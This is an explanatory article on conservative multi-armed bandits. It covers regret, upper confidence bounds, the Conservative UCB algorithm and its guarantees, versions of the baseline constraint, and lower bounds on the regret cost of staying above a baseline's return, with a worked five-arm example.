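# Conservative bandits and the cost of staying above a baseline policy's return

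## Learning without falling far below a known baseline

A conservative bandit is a learning problem in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions while keeping its total reward, at every moment, above a set fraction of what a familiar action would have earned. The familiar action is the baseline, such as the web page a company already runs or the treatment a hospital already gives. Wu, Shariff and colleagues introduced the problem in *Conservative Bandits* (2016) as a constrained form of the multi-armed bandit. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the multi-armed bandit to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards a drug as it begins to look effective.

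### Bandits, regret and the need to explore

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner plays a fixed number of rounds, n. In each round it picks one of several actions, called "arms", and receives a random reward. Each arm i has a mean reward μ_i, which the learner does not know. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the 1950s, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how people learn by having them play a machine with two levers.

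Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a slot machine that has two levers. A player has pulled each lever five times. The left lever has paid 10 dollars twice, an average of 4 dollars per pull, and the right lever has paid 10 dollars once, an average of 2 dollars. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but the difference comes from a single payout, and a player who sticks to the left lever will never find out whether the right one was just unlucky. Pulling the right lever again would give the player information but probably cost money. This is the conflict between exploring and exploiting, which every bandit algorithm has to resolve in some way.

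The usual yardstick is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,T_i(n)$$

Here μ* is the highest mean, I_t is the arm played in round t, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is the gap between arm i and the best arm, and T_i(n) is the number of times the learner has played arm i. The second form is easier to use because it shows that regret grows only when the learner plays an inferior arm, and that each such play adds that arm's gap.

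A five-armed bandit from the simulations of Wu and colleagues serves as a running example. The baseline arm has mean 0.5, one other arm is better at 0.6, and the remaining three are worse at 0.4. The baseline's gap to the best arm, Δ0, is therefore 0.1, and each of the worse arms has a gap of 0.2. An agent that always plays the baseline takes no risk, but its regret grows by 0.1 per round, reaching 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, shows that the agent has failed to learn. Good algorithms keep regret to the order of √n, or even log n, but only by playing the unfamiliar arms, three of which are worse than the baseline here.

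### Confidence bounds and the UCB rule

How much exploring is enough depends on how far the learner can trust its averages. Suppose that it has played arm i a total of T_i times and observed an average reward of μ̂_i. If the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution, the true mean probably lies between

$$\hat\mu_i - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{T_i}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{T_i}}$$

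These are the lower and upper confidence bounds. For a fixed number of plays, the chance that the true mean lies above the upper bound is at most δ, and the chance that it lies below the lower bound is also at most δ. The learner decides how often to play an arm based on past rewards, so T_i is random, and proofs account for this by choosing a smaller δ. The bounds tighten slowly. With δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.30 after 100 plays and 0.03 after 10,000. The arms in the running example differ by 0.1 or 0.2, so after 100 plays of each, the bounds are still too wide to rank them reliably.

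The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays the arm with the highest upper bound. An arm's upper bound can be high because its past rewards were high or because the learner has hardly tried it. An unplayed arm has an infinite upper bound, so the learner plays every arm at least once. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as optimism, meaning that the learner acts as if the world were as good as the data still allow. Playing a bad arm corrects the learner's optimism about it, since each disappointing reward lowers the arm's upper bound until another arm's is higher.

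Unlike an optimistic learner, a pessimistic one doesn't discover its mistakes by acting on them. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a traveller choosing between the local food and a multinational chain. A traveller who assumes the worst of the local food goes to the chain, learns nothing about the local food, and so has no reason to choose differently the next day. A safety rule built on lower bounds can add regret for the same reason.

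For UCB with δ = 1/n², Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that

$$R_n \le 3\sum_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{16\log n}{\Delta_i}$$

In the running example, this bound is about 5,500 after a million rounds, while an agent that never leaves the baseline loses 100,000. After only 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,700, which is too loose to be useful because even an agent that always played one of the worst arms would lose just 2,000. A second bound, of order √(nk log n) for k arms, avoids dividing by the gaps. No algorithm can do better than order √(nk) across all problems of this kind.

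All of this concerns the total over the run, not how low the reward may fall in the early rounds, when the learner knows least and explores most.

### A firm that cannot lose a tenth of its revenue

Wu and colleagues motivate their constraint with Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a little money from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have spent years refining the current page. The manager suspects that some alternative would earn considerably more and would like a bandit algorithm to find it, but has heard that standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first. Zonlex needs cash for its operations and cannot afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any time.

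Companies commonly limit this risk by running an A/B test on a small part of their traffic. If 90% of visitors still see the old page, the loss cannot exceed 10% even if the new page earns nothing. Deciding when to stop the test is hard because two pages that perform almost equally well take a very long time to tell apart, and a firm that stops early may choose the worse one.

Simulations support the manager's worry. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) simulated 100 arms, with the tenth best as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. An ordinary UCB learner fell below the permitted level in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, most often when the permitted loss was small. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) found a similar pattern when the learner never sees a reward and observes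 only which of two displayed options a user prefers. Unconstrained learners broke the limit in early rounds in nearly all of their tests.

Call the baseline arm 0 and its mean μ0. The cumulative constraint is then

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every round } t = 1,\dots,n$$

The conservatism level α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the learner may lose, so a smaller α makes the constraint stricter. For Zonlex, α is 0.1. The requirement that the constraint hold for every round matters most, because it rules out a plan that loses heavily in the first month and makes up for it by the end of the year.

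The distance between the two sides of the inequality is the safety budget:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

The constraint holds if and only if the budget Z_t never falls below zero. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows the UCB rule whenever a cautious estimate indicates that doing so will keep the budget at or above zero, and otherwise plays the baseline.

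Both formulas assume that the learner knows μ0. This is reasonable for a page that has run for years, and Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates μ0 along the way. Kazerouni and colleagues let the baseline be a policy that may choose a different action in each round as circumstances change, so μ0·t becomes the sum of what the baseline's actions would have earned in each round. They also caution that a company can use years of data from its old policy to estimate what that policy earns, but the data may reveal very little about actions the policy never took.

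### Versions of the constraint

Researchers have varied when this rule must hold, whether it applies to expected or realised reward, and how likely it must be to hold.

In practice, the most important difference between constraints is when they must hold. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), with clinical trials in mind, use a stagewise constraint in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, which requires each action's expected reward to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's in that round. Under a cumulative constraint, good results for earlier patients build up a budget that the learner may use to try a doubtful treatment on a later one. That is tolerable for advertising revenue but much less so for the later patient. In the running example the threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so a stagewise constraint forbids the three arms at 0.4, whereas a cumulative constraint permits them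 as long as the budget can cover the loss. A still more lenient rule applies only to the total after the last round, which lets the learner explore heavily at the start and recover later, although Zonlex could go bankrupt in between.

The formulas above constrain expected reward, so a learner can satisfy them by choosing arms with adequate means and still, through bad luck, earn the company less than the limit. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, therefore constrain the reward the learner actually receives, and they make the constraint hold with certainty. One of their examples is a start-up in debt that cannot accept any probability of missing its basic earnings. Certainty is possible because they assume that rewards are never negative and that the baseline's reward is a known constant, or at least lies within known positive limits.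 If the baseline's reward could drop to zero, no learner could guarantee anything about realised reward.

Most other work accepts a small probability δ of violating the constraint. A still weaker requirement is that the constraint hold in expectation, so that good runs can make up for bad ones. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) argues for this weaker form in many applications because high-probability constraints often produce overly cautious behaviour. For the cumulative constraint, Wu and colleagues need only a small change to guarantee the weaker form. They run the same algorithm with δ = 1/n and a slightly stricter α, which is about 0.0999 instead of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds.

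| Constraint | When it must hold | Reward counted | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative (Wu and colleagues; Kazerouni and colleagues) | running total, every round | expected | probability at least 1−δ |
| Cumulative, in expectation (Wu and colleagues) | running total, every round | expected | on average over runs |
| Cumulative, on actual takings (Du and colleagues) | running total, every round | realised | with certainty |
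| Stagewise (Moradipari and colleagues) | each single action | expected | high probability |
| Final total only (Wu and colleagues, for their lower bound) | once, after the last round | expected | on average over runs |

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) caps the expected cumulative loss at an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, rather than at a fraction of the baseline's return.

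### What a trial costs the budget

In the running example, α = 0.1 and the constraint applies to cumulative expected reward. The required total rises by 0.45 every round. A round on the baseline earns 0.5, so the budget grows by 0.05, which is αμ0. Means cannot be negative, so a round on an untried arm shrinks the budget by at most 0.45. The budget starts at zero, so to be sure of meeting the constraint, the learner must play the baseline nine times, building a budget of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, before it tries a new arm once.

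The ratio of nine to one does not depend on the baseline's mean. A trial falls short of the required reward by at most (1−α)μ0 and a baseline round exceeds it by αμ0, so μ0 cancels and the learner needs (1−α)/α baseline rounds per trial. With α = 0.01 it would need 99. A learner that knows nothing about the alternatives can therefore try them in exactly a fraction α of its rounds. For Zonlex this is the same 10% of traffic as in the A/B test, so the constrained bandit has no advantage over the old method yet.

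The actual losses are far smaller. Playing an arm with mean 0.4 reduces the budget by only 0.05, which one baseline round restores, and playing the arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15. Playing all four alternatives once, starting with the best, would leave the budget unchanged. An agent that knew the means could explore with almost no loss, although it would have no need to. The learner has to allow for a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.05 because it doesn't know the means, and only data can reduce that gap.

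A learner may need hundreds of plays to confirm that even the best arm meets the required return. If that arm's rewards average 0.6 throughout and δ = 0.01 in the confidence bounds above, the lower bound stays below zero for the first 25 plays. A learner that values the arm at its worst credible mean must therefore count those plays as worth nothing. The lower bound reaches the required 0.45 after about 410 plays, and from then on the arm's plays meet the requirement without relying on reward from other plays.

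## Conservative UCB: an optimistic proposal and a pessimistic check

A learner that assumes its early trials will earn no reward must build up a budget by playing the baseline before it can explore. It can build up the whole budget at the start of the run, or a little at a time, whenever the budget runs short. Wu and colleagues analysed both approaches, and the second has a much better regret guarantee.

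### Saving for the whole run in advance

The first approach, which they call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline for t₀ rounds and then runs ordinary UCB to the end. UCB comes with a guarantee that, with high probability, its regret over n rounds stays below some amount R_worst. Apart from logarithmic factors, this amount is of order √(Kn), where K is the number of arms other than the baseline (four in the running example). At worst, UCB could fall short of the baseline's return by the whole of R_worst. The permitted loss grows by αμ0 every round, so the learner can safely start exploring once

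$$\alpha\mu_0\,t_0 \ge R_{\text{worst}}$$

In the running example αμ0 is 0.05, so the learner waits 20 rounds for every unit of regret that UCB might incur. Each round of waiting costs Δ0, which makes the regret of the wait

$$\Delta_0\,t_0 = \frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\,R_{\text{worst}}$$

With Δ0 = 0.1 this is twice R_worst, and with a baseline gap of 0.5 it would be ten times R_worst. In general the gap can be a sizeable constant, so the constraint multiplies the regret guarantee by about 1/(αμ0). The wait also grows with the length of the run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, R_worst is 200 for 10,000 rounds and 2,000 for a million, so the learner waits 4,000 and 40,000 rounds respectively before finding out anything about the alternatives.

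Most of this saving is unnecessary. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that BudgetFirst saves enough to cover n rounds of exploration, although the budget is under the most strain much earlier. Suppose that UCB's regret after m exploratory rounds is at most C√m. The best arm earns Δ0 + αμ0 more per round than the constraint demands, so the exploratory rounds together fall short of the required return by at most

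$$C\sqrt{m} - (\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)\,m$$

The square-root term dominates at first and the linear term later, so the shortfall rises to a peak and then shrinks. On the same rough scale as before, C is √4 = 2, and the shortfall peaks at about 6.7 after 44 exploratory rounds. Saving for 133 rounds covers this peak, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million.

However, this calculation uses Δ0, which depends on the unknown best arm. A learner could safely use zero instead, but it would then wait about 400 rounds rather than 133. Conservative UCB, the second approach, doesn't need Δ0 because it checks in every round whether it has accumulated enough reward to explore safely.

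### One round of Conservative UCB

In each round t, the algorithm takes four steps.

1. It computes an upper confidence bound θ_i(t) and a lower confidence bound λ_i(t) for every arm. For the baseline, whose mean it knows, both equal μ0.
2. It finds the arm J_t with the highest upper bound. This is the arm that UCB would play.
3. It computes a lower bound ξ_t on what the safety budget would be if it played J_t.
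4. If ξ_t is at least zero, it plays J_t. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The bounds in step 1 have the form

$$\theta_i(t) = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\psi(T_i)}{T_i}}, \qquad \lambda_i(t) = \max\left\{0,\ \hat\mu_i - \sqrt{\frac{\psi(T_i)}{T_i}}\right\}$$

where T_i counts the plays of arm i before round t. The maximum is there because means cannot be negative. The function ψ has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, the intervals of all arms are correct in all rounds at once. This makes them wider than intervals for a single fixed number of plays. The simplest choice that Wu and colleagues offer is ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ). With δ = 0.01 and four alternatives, the square root is then 0.63 after 100 plays, where the simpler formula for a fixed number of plays gave 0.30. They also give a more elaborate ψ that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of plays,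 and this brings the figure down to 0.35.

The choice of ψ matters in practice. An arm whose rewards average 0.6 must reach a lower bound of 0.45 before its plays no longer count as a net loss in the pessimistic check. That takes about 2,600 plays with the simple ψ and about 560 with the elaborate one.

The check in step 3 is

$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}(t) + \lambda_{J_t}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

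The first term estimates the return from all plays so far, the second estimates the return from the proposed play, and the third is the return the constraint requires by the end of the round. The estimates use the lower end of the confidence interval for every arm except the baseline. If the intervals are correct, the constraint holds in every round. In that case ξ_t can't exceed the true budget, so a proposal that passes the check can't break the constraint. A fallback round can't break it either, because playing the baseline adds αμ0 to the true budget.

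If the baseline has the highest upper bound, no other arm can be better, provided the intervals are correct. The algorithm plays the baseline from then on and incurs no further regret.

The bounds λ carry the index t, the current round, so the algorithm revalues every past play in each round. An arm that counted for nothing when the learner first tried it can therefore count for those same plays later. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, tested what happens without this step. In those simulations the baseline's mean is unknown, rewards depend linearly on features of the actions, α is 0.05, and the learner starts with 20 past observations of the baseline alone. A learner that fixed each play's value at the time of playing fell back in 91.8% of 200 rounds, while one that could also revalue past plays fell back in 12.1%. A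 learner that used current bounds but bounded its own reward and the baseline's separately still fell back in 83.8% of rounds, so the large gain came from combining current bounds with a direct comparison of the two rewards.

Yang and colleagues note that later conservative bandit algorithms, including their own, mostly keep the same template of estimating a lower bound for the exploratory choice and then deciding between that choice and the baseline. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), which covers adversarial rewards and delayed feedback, still includes a version of Conservative UCB among its comparison algorithms.

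### From a tenth of the rounds to all of them

At the start, every alternative has a lower bound of zero, so only baseline rounds contribute to the first term of ξ_t. The check then passes only if the learner has played the baseline in at least (1−α)t of the t rounds. This leaves the same share α for exploration as in the A/B test, but UCB chooses which page the 10% see.

The two methods part ways once the lower bounds rise above zero. Let λ̄ be the average lower bound over all exploratory plays so far. Setting ξ_t to zero and solving for the share of exploratory rounds gives

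$$\text{exploratory share} = \frac{\alpha\mu_0}{\mu_0 - \bar\lambda}$$

This share equals α when λ̄ = 0. In the running example, it rises to 12.5% when λ̄ is 0.1, to 20% at 0.25 and to 50% at 0.4. At 0.45, exploration meets the constraint on its own, so the share can be 100%.

An idealised run, in which each arm's average always equals its true mean, shows how long this takes. With δ = 0.01 and the elaborate ψ, the lower bounds all stay at zero until the best arm has 34 plays and each worse arm about 18. At a rate of one in ten, these 88 or so plays take nearly 900 rounds. After that the algorithm explores more often, and its last fallback comes at around round 3,200. By then it has played the best arm about 450 times and each worse arm about 90 times, or roughly 730 exploratory plays, compared with 320 for an A/B test on 10% of traffic.

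At the last fallback, the best arm's lower bound is still 0.43, below the required 0.45. Fallbacks can stop this early because each further play of the best arm tightens its bound, which also raises the value the check assigns to the 450 earlier plays. Real runs are noisier, and an unlucky start for the best arm would delay all of this.

### The guarantee, and why fallbacks stop

Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues covers any problem in which the means lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the cumulative constraint in every round, and for every n its regret is at most U + Δ0·N, where

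$$U = \sum_{i\ge 1,\ \Delta_i\neq 0}\left(\Delta_i + \frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

$$N = \frac{2}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(K + 1 + 3L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{\Delta_i,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_i\}}\right)$$

Here L = ψ(n), which grows no faster than the logarithm of n. U limits the regret of playing inferior alternatives, which unconstrained UCB would also incur. N limits the number of fallback rounds, each of which costs Δ0, so Δ0·N is the price of the constraint. The larger of Δ_i and Δ0 − Δ_i is always at least Δ0/2, so each fraction in N is at most 2/Δ0. This leads to a simpler bound that does not depend on the gaps:

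$$R_n = O\left(\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right)$$

BudgetFirst's regret bound multiplies √n by 1/(αμ0), whereas Conservative UCB's bound has them in separate terms. As the run gets longer, the first term grows with √n, while the regret added by the constraint grows only with L.

The proof assumes that all the intervals are correct, which fails with probability at most δ. It first considers the inferior alternatives. The algorithm plays an alternative only when that arm has the highest upper bound, which must then be at least μ*, the mean of the best arm. The upper bound of arm i is at most μ_i + 2√(L/T_i), so an arm with gap Δ_i can be the UCB choice only while T_i is at most 4L/Δ_i². This gives U.

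What remains is to count the fallback rounds. Wu and colleagues do this by looking only at the last one, round τ. The check failed in that round, so ξ_τ was negative. Writing τ as the sum of all plays up to that point and rearranging gives

$$\alpha\mu_0\,T_0 < (1-\alpha)\mu_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_i\left[(1-\alpha)\mu_0 - \lambda_i(\tau)\right]$$

where T_0 is the number of baseline plays before round τ. On the left is the budget that those plays earned. On the right is the apparent shortfall of all exploratory plays, plus an allowance for the proposed one. If the right-hand side has a ceiling, so does the number of fallbacks.

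To find the ceiling, let a_i = (1−α)μ0 − μ_i be the amount by which arm i truly falls short of the required return per play. It is negative for an arm that meets the requirement. A lower bound can lie at most 2√(L/T_i) below the true mean, so the apparent shortfall of arm i is at most

$$a_i T_i + 2\sqrt{L\,T_i}$$

For an arm that exceeds the requirement, this expression rises and then falls, like the shortfall in the analysis of BudgetFirst by Yang and colleagues, and it never exceeds L/|a_i|. If the arm falls short of the requirement, the expression keeps growing with T_i, but UCB stops proposing the arm after about 4L/Δ_i² plays. Both limits apply to arms that meet the requirement without being the best, and taking the smaller one gives the maximum in the theorem. Each arm's shortfall is therefore at most proportional to L. Dividing the total shortfall by αμ0 bounds the number of fallbacks,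 and multiplying that bound by Δ0 bounds their regret.

The published proof has a small error here. It places the lower bound at most √(L/T_i) below the true mean, but the distance can be twice that. Correcting this changes the 3 in the formula for N to a 4 but does not change the order of the bound.

The argument doesn't depend much on UCB. Du and colleagues, whose check uses realised reward, apply the argument to any bandit algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than n. They use the algorithm's total regret to bound the combined shortfall of all exploratory plays, and find that the expected number of baseline plays stays below a constant that does not depend on n.

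### Meeting the constraint on average

The version that meets the constraint in expectation, with δ = 1/n, needs its stricter α because of the runs in which the intervals fail. These have probability at most δ, and their return could be as low as zero. The remaining runs make up for this if the algorithm aims for the level α′ = (α−δ)/(1−δ). The expected return by round t is then at least

$$(1-\delta)(1-\alpha')\,\mu_0\,t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

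which is what the constraint demands. Failed runs add little to the expected regret, because a run can lose at most n and the probability of failure is 1/n, for a total of at most 1. Otherwise the bound of Theorem 2 carries over with α′ in place of α and with L of order log(nK).

This works only if α is larger than 1/n by some constant factor. When α is of order 1/n, the learner is allowed to lose only a constant amount in total, however long the run lasts, and Wu and colleagues call the problem trivially hard.

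### What to play when the check fails

Wu and colleagues also consider another safe fallback, which is to play the arm with the highest lower bound instead of always playing the baseline. Since the baseline's lower bound is μ0, another arm can replace it only when that arm is almost certainly better. Such an arm adds at least as much to the budget as the baseline does and incurs less regret, so they recommend this rule in practice.

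They also state that it improves regret by at most a constant factor. They omit the proof, which they call tedious, and give two informal reasons. First, Theorem 2 already nearly matches a lower bound on worst-case regret, so there is little room to improve it. Second, UCB plays all arms about equally often until some of them prove inferior. By the time one arm's lower bound has passed μ0, the others will soon either pass it too or drop out of contention, and the fallbacks will end anyway.

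The idealised run above is an extreme case of the second reason. The last fallback occurs when the best arm has about 450 plays, but that arm's lower bound passes 0.5 only after about 1,280, so the alternative rule would never have been used.

A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, found the first reason unconvincing and asked why the algorithm didn't play the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the safety check. When UCB's first choice fails the check, another arm may still pass, and the learner would learn more from playing that arm than from playing the baseline again.

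Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested this rule in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. They generated 70 ten-armed problems, took the fourth-best arm as the baseline, set α to 0.05 and ran each algorithm for a million rounds. They reported results for the problem on which their full algorithm, which also uses a tighter safety check, had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB. Even there, changing only the choice of arm reduced regret by 12% and worked much better than falling back on the arm with the highest lower bound.

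The rule can't help at the beginning, while all alternatives have a lower bound of zero, because if one fails the check, they all do. It becomes useful once the learner knows some arms better than others.

Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that their rule lowers regret. Conservative UCB is already near-optimal in the worst case, so a worst-case bound cannot distinguish the two algorithms. They warn that such bounds may be a poor guide to which one performs better. In experiments, the reduction in regret was larger when arms shared features, so that playing one arm also gave information about others. With 30 arms described by 100 features each, the new rule cut regret by 38%, again on the least favourable of 70 problems. In a related test with the third-best arm as the baseline, the algorithm found a safe arm that was neither UCB's first choice nor the baseline in 38.7% of the first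 5,000 rounds.

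## The regret price of the constraint and its lower bound

The regret bound of Conservative UCB contains an extra term of order KL/(αμ0), which limits how much regret the algorithm adds by meeting the constraint. Another algorithm might add less, but Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that every algorithm that meets the constraint must add some.

### Why every algorithm pays

Their Theorem 9 concerns algorithms whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1−α)μ0n, whatever the means of the K alternatives. If the noise is normal with variance 1, then for some choice of those means the expected regret is at least

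$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{Kn}{c}},\ \frac{K}{c\,\alpha\mu_0}\right\}$$

where c is a constant of about 51.5. The theorem needs μ0 to lie not too close to 0 or 1. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, this condition holds for any α down to 0.0004. The term with √(Kn) is the usual cost of learning without a constraint. The term with αμ0 comes from the constraint, and in the running example it becomes the larger of the two once α drops below about 0.0056.

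The proof shows that a learner under a strict constraint can't try the other arms often enough to find a good one. Take α = 0.001. The baseline would earn 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, so the learner may lose 5 in total. Suppose that either all four alternatives are worse than the baseline by 0.2, or exactly one is better by 0.2 and the other three are worse. To have low regret in all of these cases, a learner has to tell them apart, which at this noise level takes more than 6.25 plays of each alternative on average. If all four are worse, that means more than 25 plays at a loss of 0.2 each, which exceeds the permitted 5. A learner that meets the constraint in that case must therefore have high regret in at least one of the cases with a good arm, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 155. For other values of α and n, Wu and colleagues set the gap to K/(4αμ0n), so that the loss from the necessary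 trials again equals what the constraint permits.

The bound almost follows from an earlier and more general result. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies learners that favour one arm, keeping their regret especially small when that arm is the best. If the worst-case regret against the favoured arm is B, then some other arm has a worst-case regret of at least order nK/B. The constraint limits the loss against the baseline to αμ0n. Substituting this for B cancels n and gives K/(αμ0), so the constraint's share of the bound does not depend on the length of the run. Wu and colleagues' version is stronger because it holds even for a learner that knows μ0.

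Lattimore contrasts this with problems in which the learner sees the reward of every action in every round, including those it did not take. There, the learner can keep its regret against one favoured action constant with almost no increase in its regret against the others. In a bandit problem, constant regret against one action forces regret proportional to n against all the others. The constraint therefore adds regret because the learner must use rounds, and give up reward, to get information.

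### How much budget exploration needs

Theorem 9 does not depend on the baseline gap Δ0, although each fallback round adds exactly Δ0 to the regret. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound that does depend on Δ0. They start from the expression they used to criticize BudgetFirst. If m exploratory rounds have regret C√m, those rounds fall short of the required return by C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)m. For the lower bound, they take C√m to be the regret that no algorithm can avoid.

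The constraint applies in every round, so the learner must be able to cover the shortfall at its peak. The expression is quadratic in √m and reaches its maximum at m = C²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)²), where

$$\max_m\left[C\sqrt{m}-(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\,m\right]=\frac{C^2}{4(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}$$

Only baseline rounds can pay for this, and each contributes αμ0. Dividing by αμ0 gives the number of baseline rounds, and multiplying by Δ0 gives their regret:

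$$\text{price}=\frac{C^2\,\Delta_0}{4\,\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}$$

A learner that plays the baseline at least this often incurs the regret, and one that plays it less often breaks the constraint in some environment. With A arms, counting the baseline, unavoidable regret is of order √(An), so C² is of order A. Up to a constant factor, the regret of any conservative algorithm in the worst case is then at least

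$$\max\left\{\sqrt{An},\ \frac{A\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}\right\}$$

The scale below is for the running example, with C² = 5 and with constants and logarithms dropped. The earlier figure of 133 baseline rounds included only the four alternatives.

| Conservatism level α | Peak shortfall | Baseline rounds | Price in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | about 167 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 11.9 | about 2,400 | 240 |

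On the same scale, unconstrained learning has a regret of √(5 × 10,000), or about 224, over 10,000 rounds. A loss limit of 10% therefore adds little regret, while a limit of 1% roughly doubles the total. The stricter limit adds more because each baseline round covers only a tenth as much of the peak shortfall, whose size hardly changes.

These figures show proportions and are not forecasts. In the idealised run of Conservative UCB at α = 0.1, the algorithm last fell back to the baseline around round 3,200. By then it had played about 730 exploratory rounds and 2,470 baseline rounds. The baseline rounds added about 247 to the regret, some fifteen times the figure in the table. Most of the difference comes from the confidence intervals, which must be wide enough to hold for all arms in all rounds.

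The new bound implies the earlier one from Wu and colleagues. It multiplies the constraint's term by Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0), which is less than one, but Yang and colleagues show that this factor exceeds 0.9 in the environments on which Wu and colleagues' proof relies. The factor matters when the baseline is already good.

### Near-optimal baselines and very strict limits

If the best arm in the running example were better than the baseline by only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the learner would need about 417 baseline rounds at α = 0.1 instead of 167, because a best arm with a smaller advantage makes up for bad trials more slowly. But each of those rounds would add only 0.01 to the regret, so the total regret added by the constraint would fall from 17 to about 4. This added regret approaches zero as the baseline gap Δ0 shrinks to zero, even though the number of baseline rounds rises towards 500. As the gap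 grows, the added regret rises towards a ceiling of C²/(4αμ0), here 25. It reaches half the ceiling when Δ0 equals αμ0, the loss per round that the constraint allows. A good baseline therefore keeps the added regret low only if its gap is small compared with that allowance.

Wu and colleagues also remark that the constraint adds little regret when the baseline is close to optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse. This is true, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 2 as stated. The best arm has a gap of zero, so its fraction Δ0/max{Δ_i, Δ0 − Δ_i} equals one however small Δ0 is, and the bound on the added regret never falls below 6L/(αμ0). The missing factor appears in their proof, where the best arm's apparent shortfall is at most of order L/(αμ0 + Δ0), but they drop the αμ0 from the denominator when they simplify the result.

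When α is very small, the run may be too short for the learner to explore freely. At α = 0.001, the formula gives almost 25,000 baseline rounds, but the run has only 10,000. The learner never builds up enough slack to explore freely, and its regret may be nearly as high as the 1,000 of an agent that always plays the baseline. For this reason, Yang and colleagues prove their lower bound only for sufficiently long runs. With constants dropped again, the minimum length is roughly 700 rounds at α = 0.1 and nearly 10,000 at α = 0.01.

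Wu and colleagues describe the same limit by letting α shrink as the run gets longer. If α is n^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, the regret added by the constraint grows like n^a in the worst case. At a = ½ it is of the same order as the unconstrained regret, and under any stricter constraint it becomes the larger part of the total. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, the added regret equals the unconstrained regret when α is just over 0.01.

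### Two algorithms that reach the bound

Yang and colleagues give two algorithms that match their lower bound up to constants and logarithms. The simpler one, Budget-Exploration, has the same two phases as BudgetFirst. It plays the baseline for on the order of C²/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) rounds, then switches permanently to any unconstrained algorithm whose regret is at most C√n.

Yang and colleagues thereby make the two-phase plan workable. Because the learner waits only long enough to cover the peak shortfall, the constraint adds a separate term to the regret bound, as it does for Conservative UCB, instead of multiplying √n. When the required budget is known, checking the budget in every round gives the learner no important advantage.

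In practice the algorithm rarely knows how long it must wait, because the wait depends on the unknown Δ0 and on C. A safe algorithm has to use a proven value for C. Yang and colleagues quote a regret bound for UCB of 8√(kn log n) for k arms, plus a small constant. At n = 10,000, this bound raises C² in the running example from 5 to about 2,950 and the wait from 167 rounds to about 98,000.

The second algorithm, Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration (LCBCE), needs neither number. It works with any unconstrained algorithm that supplies a lower confidence bound for each choice it has made or proposes. In each round, LCBCE adds up how far these bounds fall short of (1−α)μ0 over all exploratory rounds, including the proposed one. If the total is at most αμ0 times the number of past baseline rounds, LCBCE accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

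For a multi-armed bandit with the confidence bounds of Wu and colleagues, this is essentially the safety check of Conservative UCB with the terms rearranged. The guarantee is better because the analysis of Yang and colleagues bounds the shortfall of all exploratory plays at once, whereas Wu and colleagues bound each arm's shortfall separately and add up the results. After m exploratory rounds, the underlying algorithm's regret is at most C√m, and its lower bounds fall below the true means by at most another C√m in total, so the apparent shortfall is at most 2C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)m. Doubling C quadruples the maximum of this expression, so not knowing Δ0 raises the regret price at α = 0.1 from 17 to 67 on the rough scale of the table.

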